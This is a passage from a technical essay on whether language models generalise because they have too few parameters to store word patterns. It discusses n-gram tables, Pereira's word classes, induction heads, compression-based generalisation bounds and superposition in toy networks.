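Follow-up experiments on fairly small models, summarised by Chen and colleagues, suggest that such structure helps more than avoiding collisions. In one, giving the most frequent patterns their own rows brought no improvement for the same number of parameters. In another, building the rows from components shared between patterns gave predictions as good as Engram's with 20–27% fewer parameters in the table.

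Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Grafting*, added exact entries for the million most frequent patterns of each length from two to four tokens and used Engram for all other patterns. This raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's average score on nine tests from 52.4 to 53.9. However, they filled the exact entries with activations from a much larger trained model, so the improvement may come from what the larger model had learned.

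### Word classes

In 1957, Chomsky compared the sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colourless". He assumed that no part of either had ever occurred in English. He argued that any statistical model would therefore reject both for the same reason, although the first is grammatical and the second is not. In *Formal grammar and information theory*, Pereira (2000) objected that this is true only of models that give every unseen pattern a probability of zero. He tested the two sentences on a simple model that doesn't.

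The model predicts each word y from the word x before it, by way of 16 word classes:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(y | c), summed over the 16 classes c.

For each word, the model stores the probability that the next word will belong to each class. For each class, it stores the probability of each word. With 50,000 words and 16 classes, that makes 2 × 16 × 50,000 = 1.6 million numbers, compared with 2.5 billion in a table of all word pairs. No one defines the classes in advance. Training finds them by alternating between estimating which class best accounts for each pair of words in the text and adjusting the probabilities to fit those estimates.

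After training on newspaper text, the model gave Chomsky's grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of its reversal. This can happen even if "green ideas" never occurs in the newspapers. "Green" does occur before "fields" and "vegetables", so a class containing plural nouns is likely after it. "Ideas" appears in the same places as other plural nouns, so it has a fair probability within that class. "Ideas green" gets much less support of this kind. The model is using what it learned from other pairs, whereas a fallback rule would ignore "green" and use the overall frequency of "ideas".

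Pereira's model is the closest of these systems to what the counting argument describes, because its few parameters hold general facts about English. But Pereira built the classes into the model, as Bengio and colleagues built shared rows into their network. The model didn't discover them because it was short of parameters. His reason was also a shortage of data, not of storage. A model with billions of separate probabilities would fit chance patterns in its training text and do badly on new text.

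This saving limits what the model can predict. The formula makes p(y | x) a weighted average of the 16 values of p(y | c), so it can be above one half only if some class gives y a probability above one half. Each class can do that for just one word, so at most 16 different words can ever get a probability above one half across all 50,000 possible contexts. English has far more near-certain continuations than that, such as "Kong" after "Hong" and "versa" after "vice", and an ordinary table records them easily. The model generalises, but only in a shallow way, because it looks back just one word and so cannot connect "people" with "are" in Miller and Chomsky's long sentence.

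A model can also build patterns from their parts, which lets them share structure. *NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents an n-gram by the average of its tokens' rows in the embedding table. This gives every possible n-gram a vector without storing anything new. Patterns with the same tokens in a different order get the same vector, so collisions are between related patterns. When Qu and colleagues fed these vectors back into six existing models of up to 8 billion parameters, without further training, average scores on ten tests rose by 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points.

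### A rule that works for any pair

Suppose a new story introduces a Mrs Thistlewick, and a page later the word "Mrs" appears again. The name isn't in Infini-gram's data, so the model falls back to a shorter pattern and predicts a common surname. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how a transformer can do better by copying the name from the story.

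The mechanism uses attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that bring information from earlier positions to the current one. It takes two of them, in different layers. The earlier head adds to each position some information about the token just before it, so the activations at "Thistlewick" now include the fact that "Mrs" came before. When "Mrs" appears for the second time, the later head compares it with this added information at all the earlier positions. It finds the match at "Thistlewick" and raises the probability of that token. Olsson and colleagues call the later head an induction head. Its rule is that after A B ... A, the next token is likely to be B. (For simplicity, the example treats the surname as one token. With several tokens, the heads copy them one at a time.)

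The rule works for any two tokens. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English could not help. An attention head has four weight matrices. If the activations at each position are 4,096 numbers and each head works with 128 at a time, each matrix has 4,096 × 128 weights, so the two heads have about 4.2 million weights in total. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs. Doubling the vocabulary would quadruple the number of pairs without changing the size of the two heads. It would also double the size of the embedding table, but the model needs that table anyway to tell tokens apart.

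This is possible because the parameters hold only the procedure, and the input text supplies A and B. For the same reason, an induction head cannot predict "Kong" after the first "Hong" in a text, so something else in the model has to store that pair.

An induction head only copies, but it generalises much further than Pereira's classes, to sequences unlike anything in the training text. Nobody designs induction heads into a model; Olsson and colleagues found that they appear quite suddenly, early in training, in models with at least two attention layers. This is not evidence that a shortage of storage produces them. Copying improves predictions because real text often repeats itself. It would help even a model with room for its entire training text, because the stored text would not contain a name that first appears in the user's prompt.

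### What a shortage leaves open

The 1.6 million numbers in Pereira's model could be used in any of these four ways. They could store about 800,000 frequent word pairs, each with an address and a probability, and the program could fall back to single words for the rest. They could be the slots of a hashed table, with about 1,600 possible pairs sharing each slot. They could describe 16 word classes. Or they could form four copying mechanisms of the kind Olsson and colleagues found, since each mechanism uses a pair of heads, and a pair in the smallest version of GPT-2 has about 393,000 weights.

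In all four cases, there are 2.5 billion pairs and only 1.6 million numbers, so a system must omit patterns, let unrelated ones collide, represent what they have in common or apply a rule. Which of these it does depends on its design and on what training rewards. A large model can also do several, as DeepSeek's does by combining hashed tables with attention layers. To get from shared parameters to general structure, the counting argument needs a further premise about why training would favour common structure or rules over omission and collision.

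## Compression and the version of the argument that can be proved

One version of the counting argument can be proved without assuming anything about what training favours. If a model has few bits compared with the number of training examples, and it predicts its training text well, then with high probability it predicts new text of the same kind almost as well. The guarantee is stronger for models that can be compressed into fewer bits.

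### Prediction as a code

A token with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, as in the storage measurements above, and the costs of successive tokens add up. Suppose that a model reads "We ate fish and chips" word by word and gives these probabilities:

| Word | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| We | 1/64 | 6 |
| ate | 1/256 | 8 |
| fish | 1/32 | 5 |
| and | 1/8 | 3 |
| chips | 1/2 | 1 |

The sentence takes 23 bits, compared with 168 bits at the usual 8 bits per character. If it ended in "custard", which has a probability of 1/65,536, the last word would take 16 bits instead of 1. The code can still express an unlikely sentence exactly, but with more bits.

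*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how arithmetic coding achieves this. Each possible first word gets a segment of the line from 0 to 1 whose length is the word's probability. The program then divides the segment for "We" among the possible second words in the same way, and so on. After five words, the remaining segment is 2⁻²³ long, and 24 binary digits are enough to identify a stretch of the line inside it. The receiver divides the line with the same model and reads off the words.

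Training minimizes the average of −log₂ p, so it also makes the model a better compressor. Delétang and colleagues tested this on a gigabyte of English Wikipedia. The standard program gzip reduced it to 32.3% of its size, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 reduced it to 8.9%. But the receiver also needs the model, which takes 14 GB, so the compressed text and the model together are about 14 times the size of the original.

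The model's size matters much less when the text to be compressed is the size of its training data. The 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example take up about 72 TB, and the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, or 0.02% of that. If the model compressed this text as well as Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia, the coded text would take up about 6.4 TB, 400 times as much as the model. Recovering the exact training text would require both the coded text and the model.

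The weights without those 6.4 TB are a lossy compression, which means the original text cannot be recovered exactly. JPEG compression is also lossy, and saves space by discarding colour variations that people hardly notice. Lossy compression of text can preserve the meaning without the exact wording. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more concisely before coding them. This reduced the answers to about 3% of their original size, half the size reached by coding the original wording.

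Code lengths can also help separate memorisation from generalisation. Morris and colleagues compare a trained model with a larger reference model trained on much more text. Suppose the reference model cannot predict an eight-digit telephone number and needs 27 bits to specify it, while the smaller model needs only 5. The smaller model then holds about 22 bits of information specific to that number. If both models need 1 bit for "chips" after "fish and", the prediction is not evidence of memorisation.

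### A guarantee from counting models

Suppose that training chooses a model from all those that B bits can describe, using n independent examples from some source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The true error is the model's error rate on new examples from the same source. The small number δ is the chance that the training examples were so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails. A model with a shorter description gets a better guarantee, so this is called an Occam bound, after the principle of preferring simple explanations.

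Training chooses the model after seeing the examples, and the bound has to allow for that. Someone who guesses the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions has about a one in a million chance of getting them all right. But among a million guessers, about one can be expected to get a perfect score, and that guesser will do no better than chance on the next question.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a single model fixed in advance has an error on n examples that is lower than its true error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). B bits can describe at most 2ᴮ models, so the chance that at least one of them has such a misleading score is at most 2ᴮe^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root in the bound. The guarantee covers all these models at once, so it holds for whichever one training chooses, however training works and whether or not the model shares parameters.

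*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general form of the argument, which assigns each possible model a probability before training. Models with shorter descriptions get higher probabilities, so the bound depends on a model's compressed size rather than its number of parameters.

An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter has B = 128 billion. If we treat each of the n = 15 trillion training tokens as an independent example for now, the square root is about 0.054. If the model's most probable token is wrong for 45% of the training text, it is wrong for at most about 50.4% of fresh text of the same kind. The value of δ hardly matters, because ln(1/δ) is tiny compared with B ln 2.

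With only a million training tokens, the square root is about 211. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. The model might still do well on fresh text, but this proof can't guarantee it. For a model of this size, the gap falls below 1 only with more than 44 billion tokens. For a trillion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the gap is 0.61, which is a weak guarantee, though the model probably predicts much better than that.

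### Tokens are not independent

Neighbouring tokens depend heavily on each other, so the figure of 0.054 is not a valid guarantee as it stands. In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues dealt with this by counting whole documents as the examples, which leaves far fewer examples. If the 15 trillion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, the gap for the 8-billion-parameter model would be 1.7, which is too large to guarantee anything.

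They also wanted a guarantee for the number of bits per token, which has no maximum because p can be arbitrarily close to zero. They mixed each prediction with a small share α of a uniform guess over the V tokens in the vocabulary, so no token could take more than log₂(V/α) bits.

For the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the document-based guarantee was 70.76 bits per token, far worse than the 15.62 bits for uniform guessing. To get a useful guarantee, the researchers trained a version by adjusting only a relatively small set of numbers, which a fixed calculation turned into changes to the weights. This lowered the guarantee to 12.12 bits. But the restricted model needed 10.53 bits per token on new text, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model, and its output was often ungrammatical.

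*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens as data points without assuming that they are independent. At each position, it compares the loss on the actual next token with the average loss over all the tokens that could have followed the same context. For a fixed model, the expected difference is zero at every position, whatever came before. The running total of these differences is like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where the gambler can base each bet on earlier results but still can't expect to come out ahead. This kind of process is called a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it is likely to drift, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent examples.

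They applied this to Llama 2 models compressed to 2 bits per parameter, with a text of 1.2 trillion tokens:

| Model | Bits per token, at most | Error rate of the most probable token, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Uniform guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

These models write good text, so the guarantee now applies to models people would use. The largest model has the weakest guarantee because its size raises the bound more than its better predictions lower it.

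However, this guarantee covers new next tokens only in contexts that appear in the training text. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts allow many possible next tokens, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model that had only stored the continuations in the training text would do badly. They also estimated the guaranteed quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found that it correlated closely with their performance on other language tasks. This is encouraging, but the correlation comes from a few models of one family and isn't part of the proof.

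In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the token-based guarantee by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. For a typical model with 20 training tokens per parameter, stored at 3 bits per parameter, they put the gap at about 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits, per token. The training loss is about 2.9 bits per token, and the loss from uniform guessing is 15.6. Our 8-billion-parameter example has nearly 1,900 training tokens per parameter, so the same calculation would give a smaller gap.

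They also estimated how much information training puts into a model. They considered a sender who transmits the training text token by token, coding each token with the model as trained so far. The receiver trains an identical copy on the tokens that have arrived, and ends up with both the text and the finished model. The finished model could have coded the text in fewer bits, and the difference is a rough upper limit on the information in the model. For Pythia, a family of openly available models, this limit grew with about the square root of the number of parameters when the amount of text grew in proportion to the model. By this estimate, a model 100 times as large, trained on 100 times as much text, would hold only about ten times as much information.

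If that trend continued, the ceiling would fall below the measured capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter at roughly 30 billion parameters. Larger models trained this way would have spare capacity, so a shortage of it could not explain what they learned. But all the Pythia models are smaller than that, and Finzi and colleagues say their estimate does not explain why the information grows so slowly.

### What the guarantee excludes and allows

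The Occam bound rules out a model that recalls all its training text perfectly but fails on fresh text of the same kind, if the training text is long enough relative to the model's size. The bound depends on the model's size in bits and the number of training examples, not on the number of possible word patterns. The gap would still be 0.054 even if there were far more than 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens.

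A shortage of bits is not enough either. A tiny model that always predicts "the" easily satisfies the bound, but its error is almost equally high on training text and new text. To conclude that a model predicts new text well, we also have to measure its training error and find that it is low.

A good table of common phrases can meet both conditions. The table in the earlier example, which stores one next token for every two-token context, takes 39 billion bits. With 15 trillion training tokens, its gap is 0.030, smaller than that of the 8-billion-parameter model. The proof therefore guarantees that the table does nearly as well on new text as on the training text, even though it only looks up stored tokens.

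In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues compared their guarantee for GPT-2 with guarantees for tables of this kind. The guarantee was 7.6 bits per token for GPT-2 and 10.5 for the best table, which used one previous token. For a table that used four, it was 22.4, which is worse than guessing. GPT-2's guarantee was stronger than any of the tables', but the tables were a weak comparison. Lotfi and colleagues built them from a sample of only a million tokens, and gave missing patterns a share of a uniform guess instead of falling back to shorter patterns.

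In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues trained models on sequences whose tokens had been shuffled, which leaves little to learn except which words tend to occur together. The guarantees of generalisation got worse. The one for the single most probable token became no better than guessing, but those for bits per token and for having the right token among the top 100 were still better than guessing. A proof of generalisation can therefore hold for a model that has learned nothing about word order, and such a model is shallow enough to count as "only memorisation" in the third version of that claim.

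The guarantee also leaves room for a lot of literal memorisation. An 8-billion-parameter model could hold at most 80,000 books, which contain about 8 billion words, or roughly 0.05% of 15 trillion tokens. The model could reproduce all of them word for word and its average error would hardly change. "Text of the same kind" means text from the same source in the same proportions, so a low average error gives no assurance about a question unlike anything on the web.

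### Training as lossy compression

The Occam bound holds for any training method. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) studied what training actually does in *Learning is Forgetting*, and argue that it is lossy compression, which keeps what helps predict the next tokens and discards the rest. They measured how much models' activations reveal about the input tokens (complexity) and about the tokens that follow (expressivity). In an ideal compression, every bit kept about the input is also informative about the tokens that follow, so the ratio of expressivity to complexity is 1.

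To estimate these quantities, they ran 10,000 samples of web text through each model and recorded the directions of the activations. The more the range of directions narrows once the input token is known, the more information the activations contain about that token. They repeated this with patterns of two to four tokens. Most longer patterns are too rare to measure.

In OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published versions from many points in training, the 7-billion-parameter model went through two phases. First, its activations gained information about the following tokens. Later, once its predictions were improving only slowly, the activations gradually lost information about the input token but kept what they had about the next one. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar course, but the 1-billion-parameter model completed only the first phase and then drifted slowly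 away from the ideal ratio.

The counting argument would lead us to expect the opposite, since the smallest model has the fewest parameters and so must compress the most. The measurements don't refute the argument, because they concern activations, not the text stored in the weights. A model can discard irrelevant detail from its activations while reading and still store a telephone number in its parameters. But the measurements are evidence against assuming that a greater shortage of parameters produces better compression.

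Across 47 openly available models, those with a ratio closer to 1 scored higher on a set of six tests, with a correlation of 0.52. Expressivity alone was not significantly related to the scores. The models differ in their training data and methods, so the correlation does not show that compression caused the better scores. Conklin and colleagues cite earlier studies of simpler networks, which found that the compression phase can depend on the type of unit and that networks can generalise without it. They also liken a language model to an n-gram model whose patterns are as long as its whole context, with enough smoothing to learn from a limited amount of text. Someone who regards language models as tables with better fallback rules could accept that description.

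In an accompanying essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin draws the stronger conclusion that a lossless format memorises while a lossy one "is forced to abstract". But an n-gram table that drops its rare patterns is also lossy, and it involves no abstraction. Whether a lossy compression captures anything general depends on what it discards.

The writer Ted Chiang used the same comparison more sceptically in a 2023 New Yorker essay, "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web". He argued that the model keeps an approximation of its training text, and that people overlook the blurriness because the output is fluent prose. But he observed that the best way to compress a file of worked arithmetic would probably be to derive the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. He took the mistakes that GPT-3, a 2020 model, made with large numbers as a sign that it had not derived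 those principles.

The Occam bound shows why the difference matters. Storing the answers to a million sums of two five-digit numbers takes about 17 million bits, and with a million examples the bound gives no useful limit on the error of a model that size. For a one-kilobyte calculator program that gets all million sums right, the bound limits the true error to at most about 5%. Chiang's remark is about the best possible compression, though, and the bound doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

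In an experiment on the same contrast, Lotfi and colleagues (2024) trained some GPT-2 models on integer sequences generated by short formulas and others on random sequences of the same integers. They then stored the trained weights with fewer and fewer distinct values. Accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences, so the models trained on the formula-generated sequences needed less precise weights. That would be expected if those models had learned something about the formulas, but the experiment didn't examine what they had learned.

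## How superposition stores more features than dimensions

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Small networks do this reliably under the right conditions. People often cite superposition to support the counting argument's claim that word patterns share parameters, but these networks are short of dimensions, not parameters, and the overlapping features may have nothing in common.

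### Features as directions

At each position in a text, a layer's activations are a list of m numbers, which you can picture as an arrow in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction, and that the network represents the feature by adding an arrow in that direction. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, "French" has the direction (1, 0), and "legal language" has the direction (0, 1). The activations for a French contract are then their sum, (1, 1).

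A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations and the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. For "French", this gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. The legal language doesn't change this result because the two directions are at right angles, so their dot product is zero.

In m dimensions, at most m directions can all be at right angles to each other. So in two dimensions, the direction for a third feature, "mentions a dog", has to overlap with at least one of the others. If that direction is (0.6, 0.8), an English story about a dog would give a reading of 0.6 for "French" instead of 0, an error called interference.

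Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network to find out when training produces overlapping directions. Its input x is a list of n feature values. The network turns them into m activations, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, so h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The network reads the features back with the same weights by computing Wᵀh, whose entry i is the dot product of wᵢ with h. It then adds an adjustable number, the bias bᵢ, to each entry and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

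Each feature of the artificial inputs is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, and training minimizes the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)². Elhage and colleagues chose sparse features because many features of real data seem to be rare; for example, most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King.

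### What training does as features become rarer

In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of different importance. When the features were always active, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented all but the least important, arranging the four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

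The reason is easiest to see when a single feature is active, with value 1. The loss, added up over which feature it is, is then

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The first sum is the error in reading the active feature, which is largest if the network leaves that feature out. The second sum is interference, the false readings of inactive features. If two directions point away from each other, their dot product is negative, and ReLU turns the false reading into zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive false readings, although it lowers the correct readings too. Without ReLU, every overlap would add to the loss. Elhage and colleagues found that a network without ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

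When several features are active at once, their interference can add up, and ReLU can no longer remove all of it. This happens less often as features become rarer. With five features, two or more are active together in 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity, but in only 8% at 90%.

Larger versions behaved similarly. With 20 features in five dimensions, the less important features overlapped first, while the most important each had their own dimension until the features became very sparse. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the network stored two features per dimension, as opposite pairs, over a wide range of sparsity. At higher sparsity, it packed them more tightly, in shapes such as pentagons.

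Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results. Tom McGrath of DeepMind also found a solution that the original experiments missed, for two equally important features in one dimension without biases. If both features are often active, their weights can become almost equal, at about 0.71. The network then outputs the average of the two values for each feature, so it cannot distinguish them.

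*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a similar model, with a different activation function, in which the best arrangement can be calculated. The most important features each get their own dimension, and the least important get none. Those in between share dimensions, but only if most of their variation comes from rare, large values. Specifically, their kurtosis must be above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is either on or off meets this condition if it is on less than about 21% of the time.

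In all three versions of the five-feature experiment, the network had the same shortage of dimensions. It had to either leave features out or let them overlap, and how often the features were active determined which it did. A shortage alone therefore does not force a network to share dimensions.

### Two features in one dimension

In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the smallest case by hand. Two independent features are each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The layer has a single activation, h, and the features have the directions 1 and −1, so h is the first feature minus the second. The decoder, which reads the features back, uses ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

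| Active features | h | Readings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 and 0 | Correct |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 and 0 | Correct |
| Only the second | −1 | 0 and 1 | Correct |
| Both | 0 | 0 and 0 | Both wrong |

Both features are active with probability p², and each then has a squared error of 1, so the average total error is 2p². If the network instead stores the first feature perfectly and always outputs 0 for the second, its error is 1 whenever the second is active, so the average error is p. Superposition therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half. For features active 1% of the time, it reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

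Shi and colleagues point out that a network that drops a feature can do better than always reporting 0 for it. If it reports the feature's average value, p, its error is p(1 − p), and the ReLU decoder has the lower error only when p is below one third. This makes hardly any difference for rare features.

The result depends on ReLU. A linear decoder can only scale h and add a constant, and its best estimate of the first feature is p + h/2. When features are rare, that estimate is about 0.5 when only the first feature is active and about −0.5 when only the second is. A linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Someone who tested the layer with a linear decoder could easily conclude that it had lost much of the information about both features, although a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly.

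### Three features in a plane

With three features and two dimensions, the best arrangement has the directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). Each pair of directions has a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, the readings before ReLU are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the decoder recovers all three values exactly, whatever the strength.

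If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1. The decoder then identifies the right features but gives them half their strength. If all three are active with equal strength, their directions add up to zero. The activations are then the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours, where the three features are the amounts of red, green and blue. A dark red with a third of the full red and no green or blue is stored as the same two numbers as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds of the full green and blue. If every colour uses at most two of the three features, the two numbers are enough to identify it. This restriction excludes white and salmon, which need all three.

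### How little the directions can overlap

The arrangement at 120 degrees is the best possible for three directions in a plane. In general, for n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the Welch bound states that

largest overlap ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))),

where the overlap of two directions is the size of their dot product. The proof uses the grid WᵀW, which contains the dot product of every pair of directions. It has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to n. Their squares add up to at least n²/m, the value they reach when all m are equal, and this is also a minimum for the sum of the squares of all the dot products. Each direction's dot product with itself is 1, so these contribute n. The squared overlaps between different directions therefore total at least n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m. Dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives the smallest possible average, and the largest overlap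 cannot be below its square root.

For three directions in a plane, the bound is ½, which directions 120 degrees apart achieve. In 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.012 for 10,000 features and only about 0.016 for a million. The bound is a minimum, so the directions in a real layer may overlap more. But a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions can fit, because the number that fit within any fixed small overlap grows exponentially with m.

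Small overlaps can still add up when many features are active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, in which every pair of directions overlaps by exactly 1/7, the minimum for those numbers. Each feature is either on or off, and the decoder correctly identifies six active features.

This decoder does not work for every combination of active features. When four features are active, an inactive feature can have a reading as high as 4/7, and an active feature, which should have a reading of 1, can have one as low as 4/7. No bias can separate these two cases, so the decoder is guaranteed to be right only when at most three features are active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that in good arrangements, the number of active features for which the decoder is always right grows with about the square root of m. If the decoder only has to succeed on almost all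 randomly chosen combinations, the number grows much faster, roughly as m/log n.

A layer can store more features if fewer are active at once or if a more powerful decoder reads them. If k of n features can be active at once, the number of dimensions that a fixed linear decoder needs to work for all combinations grows roughly with k². With suitable directions, about k log(n/k) dimensions are enough for a compressed sensing method, which looks for a small set of features that would account for the activations. That method has to solve an optimization problem for every input, whereas the decoder of Elhage and colleagues has just one layer.

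### Dimensions are not parameters

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than its activations have dimensions, whereas the counting argument is about a model having fewer parameters than there are word patterns. A network can have fewer dimensions than features and still have many more parameters than features. The toy network with 400 features and 30 dimensions has 30 × 400 = 12,000 weights and 400 biases, or 31 parameters per feature. Each added feature brings another column of W and another bias, so the network never has fewer parameters than features.

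A language model's embedding table also has more vectors than dimensions. In the dense model that Cheng and colleagues described, the tokens outnumber the 2,560 dimensions by about 50 to 1, so their vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. Yet each token has its own 2,560 parameters, so the table is strictly a lookup table. Items can therefore have overlapping directions even when each has a separate entry.

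Patterns can also share parameters when feature directions don't overlap, because a transformer would apply the same attention matrices to every token even if each feature had its own dimension.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "capacity". Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that appear in discussions of capacity in this field:

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Overcompleteness ratio, n/m | How many features there are per dimension, whether or not anything can read them |
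| Feature capacity | The share of a dimension that one feature has to itself; the shares add up to at most m |
| Welch bound | The smallest possible value of the largest overlap |
| Linear-access width | The dimensions needed for one linear decoder to read any k active features |
| Sparse-recovery width | The dimensions needed when the decoder solves an optimization problem for each input |
| Information-theoretic capacity | The number of different messages the activations can carry at a given precision |
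| Computational capacity | How many new features a layer can compute from those it receives, given its parameters |

All of these differ from the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured in bits per parameter. The first six describe activations or feature directions. Only computational capacity depends on the number of parameters, and it concerns calculating new features rather than storing text.

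A layer with 4,096 activations of 16 bits each can carry at most 65,536 bits, with or without superposition. If a million features could each be on or off in any combination, recording them would take a million bits, far more than the layer can carry. But if exactly 20 of the million are on at a time, about 340 bits are enough to specify which. Superposition works because the inputs contain much less information than the number of features suggests.

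### Composition and superposition

A layer can also represent many things with few neurons by combining features. Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors, distinguishes this strategy, composition, from superposition in an informal note, *Distributed Representations* (2023). In his example, taken from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, a group of neurons, each either on or off, has to represent 16 objects made from four colours and four shapes.

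| Strategy | Neurons | A green square |
|---|---|---|
| A separate neuron for each object | 16 | Turns on its own neuron |
| Composition | 8 | Turns on the "green" neuron and the "square" neuron |
| Superposition | 4 | Turns on an arbitrary combination of neurons, such as the second and third |

Suppose a later layer has learned to respond to squares from red, blue and black ones, and then receives its first green square. With composition, the green square turns on the same "square" neuron as the others, so the later layer responds correctly to the new combination. Superposition saves neurons, but it gives each of the 16 objects an arbitrary code. The codes for the other three squares therefore give no clue to the code for the green one, and the later layer has to learn it separately.

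One advantage of the 16 separate neurons is that they can represent several objects at once. With composition, a red circle next to a blue square turns on the same four neurons as a blue circle next to a red square. With superposition, two codes may add up to the code for a third object, the same failure that occurs when all three features in the plane are active.

Using one strategy leaves less space for the other. Ten on-off neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. They can represent ten features that occur in any combination, since ten such features also have 1,024 combinations. They can also represent 1,024 unrelated items if only one occurs at a time, or 45 features if exactly two occur at a time, since 45 features form 990 pairs. Rare features leave most combinations unused, so a network can use those states for additional features.

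Another of Thorpe's codes mixes shared and separate neurons. Colours share neurons with each other, and so do shapes, but colour and shape use separate sets of neurons. Green turns on two colour neurons, and square turns on two shape neurons. The overlap among colours does no harm because an object has only one colour, and a new combination of colour and shape still gets a predictable code.

If a shortage leads a network to composition, the sharing supports the counting argument's conclusion that the model has learned general structure. Sharing through superposition is more like a hashed table, where unrelated patterns collide. Elhage and colleagues found superposition in their main experiments. Their features were independent random numbers, so there was no general structure to find, but the network still packed them into shared dimensions. Individual training examples can share dimensions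 in the same way.

In another experiment, a network had two dimensions for six features. The features formed three pairs, and the two members of a pair were always active together, though with independent strengths. When the pairs were active in more than about a quarter of the inputs, the network merged each pair into one feature, roughly the sum of its two members, and lost the difference between them. When they were active in less than about 5% of the inputs, it kept all six features, with the members of each pair side by side.

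The merging is the result closest to Hinton's account, in which a shortage of connections makes a network look for what different things have in common. But the network merged the pairs only when they occurred often, and many features of language are very rare. In this toy model, the network tends to keep rare features separate and let them overlap. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", so the experiment cannot settle what a large language model does. It does show that the same shortage can lead a network either to keep what features have in common or to pack separate features together.

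### Overlap without a shortage

Interest in superposition grew out of the observation that many individual neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has plenty of them, so polysemanticity alone does not show that the network had too few.

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with at least as many neurons as features. Because the initial weights are random, two unrelated features may start out most strongly connected to the same neuron. Training then strengthens these connections if something favours using few neurons for each feature, such as a penalty on large activations or noise in the neurons. The neuron can therefore end up representing both features, which Lecomte and colleagues call incidental polysemanticity.

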